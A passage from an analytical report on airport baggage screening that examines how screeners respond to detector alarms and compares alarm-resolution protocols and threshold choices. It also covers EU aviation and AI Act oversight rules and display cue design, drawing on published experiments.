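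A screener who judged every alarm correctly would act on exactly 30% of them at a PPV of 0.3 and 50% at a PPV of 0.5, so this close match between overall compliance and PPV doesn't necessarily show distrust. Better evidence for a cry-wolf effect is that screeners dismissed about half of the 86% detector's true alarms on bare explosives. They didn't ignore alarms at random, since they acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, and on complete bombs more often than on bare explosives.

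Some of those dismissals may have had little to do with earlier false alarms. A screener who generally trusts the detector may still clear a bag after looking at a marked lump of organic material and seeing nothing wrong. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing how often explosives appear while keeping the images and the detector the same.

The low threshold did not send many more harmless bags to secondary screening. Screeners cleared most of the false alarms from the 86% detector, so the combined false-alarm rate was similar with all three detectors.

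### What a laboratory PPV can tell an airport

Hügli and colleagues advise giving operators clear instructions on how to respond to alarms if the PPV is below 0.5. CASRA recommends telling them to send every alarmed bag to secondary screening. Automated decision would have the same effect without relying on the screener to follow the instruction. Computer simulations cited by CASRA indicated that a checkpoint could test all alarmed bags for traces of explosive without losing throughput if the detector alarmed on around 5% of bags. CASRA considers an alarm rate of 20% impractical.

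A PPV of 0.5 is of little use for distinguishing between airports, because practically every airport is below it. All the settings in the first table are below 0.5 even with planted threats included, and without them the PPV is several orders of magnitude lower. Taken literally, the advice means that screeners should always have instructions. That may well be right, but whether a checkpoint can carry them out depends on how many bags it can search.

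An alarm can be worth acting on even if the probability that it is true is below 0.5. Suppose that a secondary search costs €5 and that 120,000 alarms are false for each true one. Searching every alarmed bag then costs about €600,000 for each bomb found, far less than the loss of an airliner and its passengers. A screener who dismisses an alarm as probably false is right about the probability, but the airport may still want the bag searched.

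Explosives were also much more common in the experiment than at a live checkpoint. Its hit rates, false-alarm rates and PPVs imply that roughly 9% of the images contained them. The PPV at a live checkpoint would therefore be lower, and if compliance kept falling in step with it, screeners would act on almost no alarms. The experiment tested PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5, so it can't show whether that happens. An airport can reasonably conclude that screeners tend to dismiss true alarms on threats they can't recognise and that a detector with a high false-alarm rate doesn't solve this, but the experiment's percentages don't apply to live checkpoints.

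In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data from live air traffic control around 497 alerts that warned of two aircraft coming too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them. Controllers had often acted before the alert came. This is encouraging, but more than half of the alerts were true, and no airport detector comes close to that proportion. Controllers also follow the same aircraft for some time and can see a conflict develop, whereas a screener gets one look at an unfamiliar bag.

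Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) found a proportion of false alerts much closer to an airport's in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*. Experts classified 313 alerts, nearly all of those they examined, as false. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said that false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said that they understood the traffic situation less well as a result. These opinions don't show whether anyone ignored a true alert, and counting unanswered alerts wouldn't show it either. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, controllers did not respond to most alerts in live data, but many of the alerts were very brief.

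### Too many alarms or too many misses

The designer of an imperfect detector can choose whether false alarms or misses are more common. False alarms should reduce compliance, because an alarm means less, and misses should reduce reliance, because people have to keep checking for themselves.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range on half of the 80 trials, and the students had to report it. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone version caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone version never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 of the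 40 failures.

Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm did worse than students with no alarm. Their d′ for noticing failures was 2.04, compared with 3.03 without an alarm and 2.61 with the miss-prone alarm. The difference between the last two was not significant. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm agreed with 93% of the true alarms but took 1.7 seconds to respond, compared with 0.4 seconds with the perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. More surprisingly, they also steered worse while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure and they had no need to check the gauge then. False alarms had reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

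Both aids were extreme, and each group had only about eight students. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used a task closer to baggage screening and aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers after a red or green signal indicated whether to expect it. The experimenters varied the PPV and the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that no threat is present when the detector gives no alarm. They measured compliance as how far a red signal lowered a person's criterion compared with trials without signals, and reliance as how far a green signal raised it.

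Lowering the NPV from 0.95 to 0.75 did not affect compliance, but lowering the PPV from 0.95 to 0.75 removed reliance entirely, even though the green signals were right 90% of the time in both conditions. The students learned after every trial whether the signal had been right, so the whole explanation can't be that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more easily than misses, as Dixon and colleagues had suggested. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may instead be more afraid of missing a threat, and stop relying on the aid when it gives no alarm as soon as they distrust it for any reason.

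Not every experiment favours miss-prone aids. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of people flying a simulated drone. Misses drew their eyes away from a second task, which was watching the ground, while false alerts made them slower to respond to an alert. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) found that an alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. It concludes that higher false-alarm rates can be justified because misses are harmful.

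How people make up for misses is clearest in an experiment by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*. Sixty-five engineering students monitored four gauges while doing two other tasks. Without an alarm they detected 73% of the failures. Four groups had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of failures and never gave a false alarm, and all four did better than that:

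| Failures the alarm caught | Failures detected by person and alarm together | Share of the alarm's misses that people caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 91% | 70% |
| 75% | 92% | 70% |
| 88% | 93% | 46% |
| 94% | 96% | 33% |

The last column assumes that every alarm led to a detection. When the weakest alarm missed a failure, students caught it nearly as often as unaided students caught failures overall, but they spent increasing time looking at the gauges, and their steering got worse over the half-hour. Students with the best alarm caught only a third of the failures it missed. This estimate is rough because the alarm missed only three failures per student, but it fits the laptop experiment, in which screeners missed most of the bombs the detector had not marked.

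At a checkpoint, a detector's silence is nearly always right because threats are so rare. With one bomb per million bags and the 75% detector, only about one unmarked bag in 3.6 million contains a bomb. A detector that never alarmed would have almost as good an NPV. Screeners see false alarms every hour but learn of a miss only if they find the threat themselves or somebody planted it. Their experience therefore gives them much more reason to trust the silence than the alarms. If the laboratory results hold at work, frequent false alarms might at least keep some screeners searching for themselves. No airport should plan on that, because the students could take the extra attention from a second task, while screeners have only the few seconds they spend on each bag.

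### Does an aid have to be right 70% of the time?

Researchers often repeat the rule that an aid does more harm than good if it is right less than about 70% of the time. The rule comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons of aided and unaided performance by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed. A straight line through the scores crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

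Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect rather than its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. Only two of the 12 studies contained any negative effects, and without them there would be no crossover point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the published version of the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

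Some aids below the rule's minimum reliability still helped considerably. Onnasch and colleagues chose their 69% alarm to test the rule, and it raised detection from 73% to 91%, though attention suffered. Rein and colleagues also list a visual search experiment in which a 67% reliable aid produced very large gains. They found no dependable relationship between an aid's PPV and its benefit either. In a baggage-screening experiment with volunteers, an aid whose alarms were true only 47% of the time improved performance, as did an aid with a PPV of 23% in another search task. These participants were not screeners, and less skilled people have more to gain, but the results are hard to reconcile with a fixed minimum for either reliability or PPV.

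The rule has a more basic problem for airports, because reliability here means accuracy, which depends on prevalence. In the experiment by Hügli and colleagues, where about 9% of the images contained explosives, the detector that found 86% of them was right on roughly 81% of the images. The weakest detector found only 21% of the explosives but was right on 88% of the images, because it raised fewer false alarms. At live prevalence both would easily pass the 70% test, and so would a detector that never raised an alarm. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the threshold when they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and fell short when they counted none of them.

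### Choosing a threshold

An airport can't always choose freely. European rules set minimum performance standards for explosives detectors, and CASRA reports that machines certified to the C2 standard had hit rates of 80–90% with false alarms on about 20% of bags when they used several flat views. Where a choice remains, the evidence suggests working from the checkpoint's limits towards the threshold:

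1. Obtain the detector's hit rate at several thresholds, separately for each type of threat, and its false-alarm rate on the airport's own passenger bags.
2. Work out how many more bags per hour the secondary screening staff can check, after subtracting those that screeners already send them for other reasons.
3. Decide the largest share of each type of threat that the airport is prepared to miss, before looking at which thresholds are affordable.
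4. If screeners may clear alarms, use planted threats to measure how many true alarms they clear.
5. Choose the lowest threshold that the secondary staff can handle, and check the combined result against the limit from step 3.

Suppose a lane screens 200 bags an hour. Secondary staff can check 18 of them, and screeners already send them 8 for other reasons. That leaves 10, so the detector can alarm on 5% of bags. With the d′ of 1.9 in the first table, at that rate it would find 60% of bare explosives. If the airport requires at least 70%, this setting isn't good enough. Raising the false-alarm rate to 10% would bring the hit rate to 73%, but secondary staff would have to check another 10 bags an hour. Otherwise the airport needs a detector with a higher d′.

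The stricter setting with a compulsory search finds at least 60% of the bare explosives. Lowering the threshold and letting screeners clear the false alarms would find at most 57% if screeners dismissed half of the true alarms, as they did in the experiment by Hügli and colleagues. With 20% false alarms, the detector marks 86% of the bare explosives. Screeners would keep half of these, or 43%, and could add at most the 14% that the detector left unmarked.

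This comparison depends on how many true alarms screeners follow, which is why step 4 includes measuring this on site. For the lower threshold to reach 60% through its alarms alone, screeners would have to act on 70% of the true ones. The airport can estimate this share to within about ten percentage points from 100 planted threats that the detector marks. It should count true and false alarms separately, because a single compliance rate doesn't distinguish good judgement from distrust. It should also repeat the measurement after any change of threshold, because the change affects how often alarms are right and the old figure may no longer apply.

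## Deciding who resolves an alarm

If an airport lets screeners dismiss alarms, they may dismiss a true one. The airport can instead search every alarmed bag, whatever the screener thinks of the image. It can also show screeners only the images on which a detector has alarmed. These choices change how many threats the checkpoint finds and how many people it needs, even with the same detector and threshold.

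### One bag under three protocols

Suppose a backpack contains a tablet computer and a large piece of cheese, and the explosives detector puts a frame around the cheese.

Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener searches the whole image, as with any other bag, and also judges the framed area. If satisfied that the area shows cheese, the screener lets the bag go, and otherwise sends it to secondary screening. Few bags end up there, so the queue stays short and the airport needs few people to search them. But a screener can clear a true alarm as easily as a false one. The screener may also overlook a threat that the detector left unmarked or, in a miscue, recognise the cheese in the frame and stop looking before finding a knife elsewhere in the bag.

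Under automated decision, the alarm alone sends the backpack to secondary screening. The screener can't clear the alarm, so they can't dismiss a true one by mistake. A threat still gets through if the detector and the screener both miss it, or if the colleague at secondary screening fails to find it. Every false alarm now leads to a search, which takes staff and space and delays the passenger. The screener's workload hardly changes, because they still have to search every unmarked image fully. They also have to search marked images fully if the colleague only tests the bag for traces of explosive, since that test can't reveal a knife.

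Alarm-only viewing needs both kinds of detector, because an explosives detector alone would let guns and knives through. If neither detector alarms, the backpack goes back to its owner and nobody looks at the image. If either does, the image appears on a screener's display. The airport still has to decide whether the screener may clear the alarm, so it has to combine alarm-only viewing with one of the other two protocols. Alarm-only viewing needs fewer screeners for the same number of bags, but a threat that both detectors miss passes primary screening with no further chance of being found.

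### Bombs inside electronic devices

Huegli and colleagues' experiment with electronic devices shows in detail what happens when screeners may clear alarms. All 100 participants were certified screeners from one international airport. The analysis excludes two who had received the same participant number, because their data could not be told apart. Of the remaining 98, 47 had worked for less than a year.

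Huegli and colleagues randomly assigned the screeners to three groups. One group inspected devices in trays without using a detector, the second used a simulated explosives detector to inspect devices in trays, and the third used the same detector to inspect devices inside bags. Each screener judged 384 images and had up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife. The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs (75%) and raised false alarms on 34 of the images without a bomb (9%). It never marked a gun or a knife.

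Before the test, the screeners learned the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate and practised on 56 images with feedback. So those who dismissed its alarms knew how accurate it was.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
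| Unmarked harmless images that screeners passed | 91% | 97% |

The detector helped screeners find bombs in trays, but screeners working with it still found a smaller share of bombs than it had marked, by about 25 percentage points with trays and 35 with bags. Screeners in all three groups found guns well, and the detector did not distract them from guns and knives.

With trays, screeners who had the detector also rejected nearly twice the share of harmless images as those without it. Few of these extra rejections can have come from believing false alarms. Screeners acted on 13% of the false alarms, or about 1% of all harmless images, but they also rejected 9% of the harmless images that had no frame. Having a detector may have made them more suspicious in general, or this group may have been more cautious from the start.

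Huegli and colleagues attribute the difference between trays and bags to difficulty. They argue that screeners find true alarms harder to recognise in a full bag while false alarms remain frequent, and that this leads to a cry-wolf effect. The figures in the table also allow a somewhat different explanation. If acting on a true alarm counts as a hit and acting on a false one as a false alarm, the screeners' d′ for judging alarms was 1.33 with trays and 1.30 with bags. With d_a and a slope of 0.6, the values were 1.06 and 0.90. So screeners were at most a little worse at telling true alarms from false ones in bags, and much of the difference may come from how readily they rejected any alarm. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they suggest that instructions could get screeners to act on some of the true alarms they dismissed.

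Asking screeners about trust would not have shown a manager which of them dismissed alarms. In the study by Huegli and colleagues, 59 people from the two groups with a detector completed a 12-item trust questionnaire. Their answers did not correlate significantly with how often they followed alarms or relied on the detector when it gave no alarm (correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.20).

Experts drew the detector's frames by hand, so its hit rate was exactly the same in trays and in bags. This isolates the screeners' behaviour but leaves open whether a real detector works as well on a full bag as on a single device in a tray.

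### What each protocol would have found

The results for devices inside bags make it possible to compare the protocols. Under on-screen alarm resolution, which the experiment used, the checkpoint catches the marked bombs on which screeners act, plus the unmarked bombs that they find themselves:

0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 ≈ 39%

It also sends some harmless bags to secondary screening, for either reason:

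0.09 × 0.08 + 0.91 × 0.03 ≈ 3%

Automated decision would send on all of the marked bags, so the share of alarms that screeners follow drops out of the calculation:

Bombs: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.18 ≈ 80%

Harmless bags: 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.03 ≈ 12%

The table adds two versions of alarm-only viewing. It leaves out the prohibited-item detector that an airport would also need, which would raise its own alarms.

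| Protocol | Bombs sent to secondary screening | Harmless bags sent there | Searches per hour on a lane with 200 harmless bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen alarm resolution | 39% | 3% | 7 |
| Automated decision | 80% | 12% | 23 |
| Alarm-only viewing, all explosives alarms searched | 75% | 9% | 18 |
| Alarm-only viewing, screeners may clear alarms | 35% | 1% | 1 |

Automated decision finds twice as many bombs as on-screen resolution but needs more than three times as many searches. For devices in trays, the same calculation shows that on-screen resolution finds 54% of bombs and leads to searches for 9% of harmless images, compared with 85% and 17% for automated decision. The earlier experiments by Hättenschwiler and colleagues show a similar pattern, although they come from the same research group.

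The calculation assumes that screeners would search unmarked bags just as well under automated decision. They might do better, since they would no longer spend time judging alarms. They might also do worse, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rarer. Marked bags would automatically go to secondary screening, so screeners would decide only on unmarked bags, and only 4 of the 338 unmarked images contained a bomb. Some screeners might also feel that the machine is now responsible for finding bombs. But even if they found none of the unmarked bombs, automated decision would still catch 75% of the bombs, against 39% with on-screen resolution.

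The quality of the secondary search matters more, because staff can miss a bomb in a bag sent for search. If they find nine in ten of the bombs sent to them, they find 35% of all bombs with on-screen resolution and 72% with automated decision. Automated decision gives them three times as many bags to search, so they may search less thoroughly. It would lose its advantage only if this made them miss about half of the bombs they would otherwise have found.

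The queue is a more immediate problem. The example lane in the section on thresholds could search 18 bags an hour. If 23 need searching, the backlog grows by five bags every hour until staff take shortcuts or the lane stops. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, which CT-based detectors may reach, automated decision would lead to about 16 searches an hour. The lane could just keep up with that on average, though some bags would wait whenever several alarms came close together.

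### The case for letting screeners clear alarms

One argument for resolving alarms on screen is that nearly all alarms at a real checkpoint are false. It may be obvious to a screener that the item the detector has framed is a piece of cheese, and opening the bag to confirm it seems a waste of time. With devices inside bags, screeners dismissed 92% of the false alarms. On the example lane, that would reduce the searches caused by explosives alarms from 18 an hour to one or two. Passengers would wait less, and colleagues would have more time for the bags that did look suspicious.

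Screeners' judgement also has some value. They acted on 46% of the true alarms and 8% of the false ones, so the bags they sent on were far more likely to contain a bomb than the bags they cleared.

Huegli and colleagues reply that the detector is better than screeners at finding these bombs, so screeners should not be able to overrule it. Screeners cleared 92% of the false alarms, but they also cleared 54% of the true ones, and no airport can avoid this trade-off while harmless and dangerous devices look alike to screeners. Huegli and colleagues recommend letting passengers leave devices in their bags if the explosives detector meets the C2 standard, and sending every bag that triggers an alarm to secondary screening. Screeners should still inspect every image carefully for bombs that the detector misses.

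The reply is convincing for threats that screeners can't recognise. The recommendation to leave devices in bags has weaker support, because it depends on the simulation's assumption that the detector finds as many bombs in full bags as in trays. Even with that assumption, the calculation gives 80% for bags and 85% for trays. Airports may accept this loss because passengers unpack less and the lane handles fewer items. The researchers also conclude that leaving devices in bags did not slow screeners down. In their results they describe somewhat slower responses in that group, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

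Trained screeners, however, recognise most guns and knives from their shape, so a screener who sees a frame round a hairdryer has good grounds for clearing the alarm. An airport can therefore sensibly let screeners resolve alarms from a prohibited-item detector while sending all explosives alarms to secondary screening.

One compromise is to let screeners clear an explosives alarm only when they can say what the marked object is. European rules do this for some older machines. The condition should work for cheese but probably helps less with electronic devices, because a screener may correctly identify a laptop and still not know whether it has been tampered with. Participants in the experiment only chose between "OK" and "NOT OK", so we can't tell from their answers how many dismissals the condition would have prevented.

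Better ways of checking alarmed bags would weaken the case for on-screen resolution, because each search would take less effort. The UK's Department for Transport invited proposals for such techniques, according to Passenger Terminal Today. It reasoned that primary screening already detects a wide range of threats with workable false-alarm rates, so the next improvement could come in how alarms are resolved.

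Huang and colleagues propose two ways of combining the decisions of inspectors and a machine. They recommend "Reject-priority" where security requirements are strict and "Clear-priority" where traffic is heavy. They report that their hybrid method saves labour and time. Some of the researchers work for a technology company, and the data come from a single site.

### Alarm-only viewing in 2025 and 2026

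Alarm-only viewing could save the most staff. Suppose the explosives detector alarms on 9% of harmless bags and the prohibited-item detector on 20%, the rate of the machine at the Chinese inspection site. If the two alarm independently, 27% of harmless bags set off at least one alarm. A screener would look at about 54 images an hour instead of 200 and could cover three lanes, or fewer if images with alarms take longer to judge.

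Alarm-only viewing lets through threats that the detectors miss but a screener would have found. Data from Huang and colleagues give a rough idea of how many. The inspectors alone found about 4% of the threats that either they or the machine found, and these would have passed under alarm-only viewing. The machine alone found about 10%, and the inspectors might have caught some of these with fewer images to look at.

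The experiment with electronic devices probably understates how much bomb detection would fall if screeners saw only alarmed images. Alarm-only viewing with compulsory searches came within five points of automated decision in that experiment because screeners found so few of the unmarked bombs. In the 2020 experiment by Hügli and colleagues, where screeners could see more of the bombs' parts, they found at least 73% of those that the weakest detector had left unmarked. If they did equally well on the bombs missed by a detector with a 75% hit rate, showing them only alarmed images would lower detection by about 18 points. The loss may be smaller, because a better detector's misses could be harder for people too, and because a prohibited-item detector may recognise parts of a bomb. Smiths Detection's product page *APIDS* lists blasting caps among the objects that its software detects.

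New weapons are a particular worry. The European Union's *AI powered weapons detection* (2026) explains that the performance of detection software depends critically on the amount, quality and diversity of its training images. A screener who has never seen a certain weapon may still notice that something in the bag looks odd, but with alarm-only viewing, the screener gets that chance only if one of the detectors alarms on the bag.

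The clearest official account of a test is CATSA's *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), a June 2026 update from the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority. It describes preliminary trials of a prohibited-item detector for CT scanners at the authority's test facility, where officers review only images with an alarm for a possible explosive or prohibited item. CATSA expects this to improve detection by focusing officers' attention on riskier images. That is plausible because threats are less rare among images with alarms, but it applies only to threats that the detectors mark.

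The update gives no results. CATSA was working with the regulator, Transport Canada, to start an airport trial, and the two had only just begun formal discussions about detection requirements and algorithm approval. Since December 2025, CATSA has also been collecting data with a detector on a conventional multi-view scanner at Toronto Pearson airport to assess the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Both rates should be known before any decision on alarm-only viewing. An earlier issue of CATSA's *Beyond the Checkpoint* had described the planned trial more modestly, as a test of detection that could lead to fewer searches.

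Sellers describe alarm-only viewing as closer than this. In an April press release, Smiths Detection (2026) claimed that European certification of its detector "clears the way for alarm-only screening" and that operators can skip routine image review. On its product page, the company still says that the software will allow this "in future", in combination with automatic explosives detection. In a January 2026 press release carried by AAP, the Australian news agency, SeeTrue similarly claimed that its software "enables" the protocol when airports combine it with C3-standard explosives detectors.

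Trade reports can make manufacturers' claims sound firmer than they are. The Smiths press release describes a detector approved for use with one of the company's scanners and "designed for" alarm-only work. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, wrote that the detector is approved both for use with the scanner and for alarm-only work. The European tests measure whether equipment meets a performance standard. Passing them makes alarm-only viewing technically conceivable, but doesn't show how a checkpoint performs when nobody looks at most of the bags.

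In the most publicized deployments, such as Frankfurt's, the software is presented as an aid to staff. SeeTrue says in a July 2026 press release that its software has run in lanes for pre-vetted passengers at Indianapolis airport and shows its results on the scanner operator's display.

### Human oversight in European aviation rules

The European rules described in the first section already combine the three protocols. Screeners may clear alarms from a prohibited-item detector but generally not from an explosives detector. A bag that neither detector flags may pass without a screener looking at it. The exception for older explosives detectors applies only in lanes without a prohibited-item detector.

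Alarm-only viewing requires a prohibited-item detector, so an airport that introduces it can't let its screeners clear explosives alarms. European law allows the version in the table above that catches 75% of the bombs, but not the one that catches 35%. The airport may need fewer screeners, but it has to search every bag that sets off the explosives detector.

The European Commission (2023) also accepts prohibited-item software for screening the belongings of airport staff and other non-passengers only in combination with explosives detection equipment. A later draft, the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2025), covers topics such as explosives detection dogs and airport supplies and would not change who has to look at an image of cabin baggage.

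National authorities can require more than the European standard, as Germany did for the Frankfurt software. The Dutch counterterrorism authority, NCTV, also set its own detection requirements, according to Passenger Terminal Today. Strict requirements matter most with alarm-only viewing, because no screener can catch what the software misses.

### How the EU AI Act reaches baggage detectors

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it would not by itself rule out alarm-only viewing.

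Article 14 of the Act also doesn't apply directly to baggage detectors. Annex I lists European product laws in two sections, and the basic regulation on aviation security, No 300/2008, is in Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems related to products under Section B laws, and Article 14 is not one of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept this arrangement. Its preamble explains that such systems follow their own sector's legislation and are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act.

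The EU AI Act's *Article 102* (2024) adds a sentence to the aviation security regulation. It requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it adopts detailed measures on the approval and use of security equipment that involves AI. This gives the Commission more discretion than an obligation to copy the requirements would. The provision has applied since 27 July 2026 and puts a duty on the Commission when it drafts new measures, not on airports that already run a detector.

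The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. According to the European Union, software that serves only to assist users, automate a task or make a service more efficient does not have such a function. This exclusion should not cover baggage detectors because, although sellers also advertise their efficiency, finding weapons is clearly a safety purpose. The Act's rules on classifying such systems do not apply until 2 August 2028.

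An addition to the AI Act could allow some of the missing evidence to be gathered earlier. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows Article 60a among the few articles that now apply to Section B systems. Under this article, a member state may allow tests of these systems in real-world conditions, including tests of whether they meet the Act's oversight requirement. The state must first adopt a detailed framework and notify the Commission. In a trial of alarm-only viewing under such a framework, screeners could inspect a random sample of the bags that raised no alarm and count the threats the detector missed.

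## Designing the display

A screener who is allowed to clear alarms has to judge them from what the display shows. The designer decides whether the display marks the suspect object with a frame or only warns that the bag contains one. The designer also decides whether to show how strong the evidence is, and whether the alarm appears before or after the screener has judged the image. These choices can change how many threats the screener finds, even though the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

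### A frame or a warning

A direct cue marks where the suspected threat is, usually with a frame. An indirect cue, such as the word "Target", only indicates that the image contains one. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, compared the two with 140 untrained people searching X-ray images of cabin baggage. Twenty had no aid. The others had direct cues, indirect cues, or a free choice between direct, indirect and no cues, and the aid was either highly reliable or less so. Direct cues had a clear advantage in both detection and speed.

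An indirect cue leaves all the searching to the person, who may look through the bag, find nothing and conclude that the warning was false. A frame shortens the search, but this is a problem when the frame is in the wrong place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) measured these two effects separately in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*.

Müller and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 30 people, in a simulated chocolate factory. Participants had five seconds to decide whether any of the 81 chocolate bars in a mould was faulty. Before each image, a message showed whether the software had classified the mould as faulty. In one half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Müller and colleagues call the box a visual explanation because it shows which part of the image led to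 the verdict, but for the person at the screen it is a direct cue. The simulated software was right on 70% of the moulds, and its errors were evenly divided between misses, false alarms and boxes that marked an intact bar when the fault was elsewhere.

The table gives the error rates from the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see.

| What the software did | Errors with the message only | Errors with message and box |
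|---|---|---|
| Fault present, box on the fault | 33% | 2% |
| Fault present, box on an intact bar | 29% | 54% |
| Fault present, verdict "okay" | 43% | 51% |
| No fault, box on an intact bar | 10% | 7% |
| No fault, verdict "okay" | 3% | 2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Over all trials, the box cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But when the box was on the wrong bar, participants missed more than half of the faults. Eye tracking showed that this was because they searched less. On these moulds, the box reduced the time they spent searching the rest of the image from 2.6 to 1.6 seconds, and they looked at the fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Most people still searched somewhat, and only a few gave up almost at once. In the first experiment, which included easier faults, a correct box lowered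 errors by 14 percentage points and a misplaced one raised them by 10.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often a box has to be in the right place to be useful. In the second experiment, among faulty moulds that the software also called faulty, a correct box prevented 31 errors per 100 moulds and a misplaced one caused 25. Adding boxes therefore reduces the number of missed faults if more than about 45% of them are in the right place. The same calculation for the first experiment gives about 42%. In both experiments, 82% of the boxes were in the right place. The real break-even point could be different, because people would probably pay less attention to boxes that were wrong more often. Still, a detector that usually marks the right object should clearly show where that object is.

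The shape of the mark may also matter. Müller and colleagues cite a 1993 study of radiological images by Krupinski and colleagues, in which full circles helped people detect tumours inside the marked area more than dashed circles or a pair of bars did. The full circles also made people worse at finding tumours outside it. A designer can choose a less dominant mark to limit this harm, but would give up some of the benefit inside the marked area.

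### Explosives alarms on bags that contain a knife

If an explosives detector marks the cheese in a bag that also contains a knife, it produces a miscue, even though it was not built to find knives and has only made an ordinary false alarm. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such alarms make professionals overlook other threats.

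They tested 112 certified screeners from one airport and analysed the results of 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete data. Each screener judged 534 coloured images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated explosives detector marked 48 of the bombs (75%) and raised 32 false alarms, on about 7% of the images without a bomb. Screeners had 15 seconds per image and had to click on the threat before rejecting a bag, so finding the wrong object did not count as a hit.

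The three groups of screeners differed only in where the wrong alarms appeared:

| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | On bags with a gun | On bags with a knife | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |

Screeners in the two groups with miscues detected knives less often than those in the group without them, by about eight percentage points. Results for guns were less clear, as only the group with both kinds of wrong alarm found significantly fewer. Bomb detection did not differ significantly between groups and was well above the detector's own 75% in all of them. Response times did not differ either, so working faster does not explain why the screeners with miscues missed more knives.

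The eight points are an average over all knives, including those in bags without an alarm. If the whole loss came from the miscued knives, screeners would have found those about 16 percentage points less often in the group with miscues only, where half of the knives were miscued, and about 32 points less often in the group with both kinds of error, where a quarter were. These are rough estimates from comparisons between groups, but a smaller loss in the group with miscues only would make sense, because a wrong alarm there always meant that the bag contained a gun or a knife. Screeners had practised on 66 images with feedback and could have learned to keep looking after recognising a wrong alarm. Huegli and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. At a checkpoint, nearly every wrong alarm is on a harmless bag, so screeners would learn to stop looking after recognising one.

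On the other hand, miscues would affect far fewer knives at a checkpoint than in the experiment. If an explosives detector wrongly alarms on 7% of bags, whether or not they contain a knife, it miscues 7% of the knives. If each miscue lowers the chance of detecting the knife by 16 to 32 percentage points, screeners would miss an additional 1–2% of all knives. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would miss an additional 3–6%. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm in real work because threats are rarer there. Each miscue may do more harm, but the overall loss wouldn't necessarily exceed the eight points they measured.

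The experiment also can't show whether an explosives detector with miscues is worse for knife detection than no detector, because every group had a detector. The 2022 experiment with electronic devices included screeners without a detector, and it found that the detector did not distract screeners from guns and knives. However, that experiment did not vary how many of the wrong alarms were miscues.

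Earlier studies found larger effects from misplaced marks. In research on mammography, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that when a computer marked healthy tissue in an image with cancer elsewhere, readers tended to conclude that the patient had no cancer. Kunar and colleagues (2017) also found that readers benefited less when the marks were in the wrong place. In a study by Goh and colleagues (2005), students searching for knives in grey X-ray images missed most of them when the aid marked something else.

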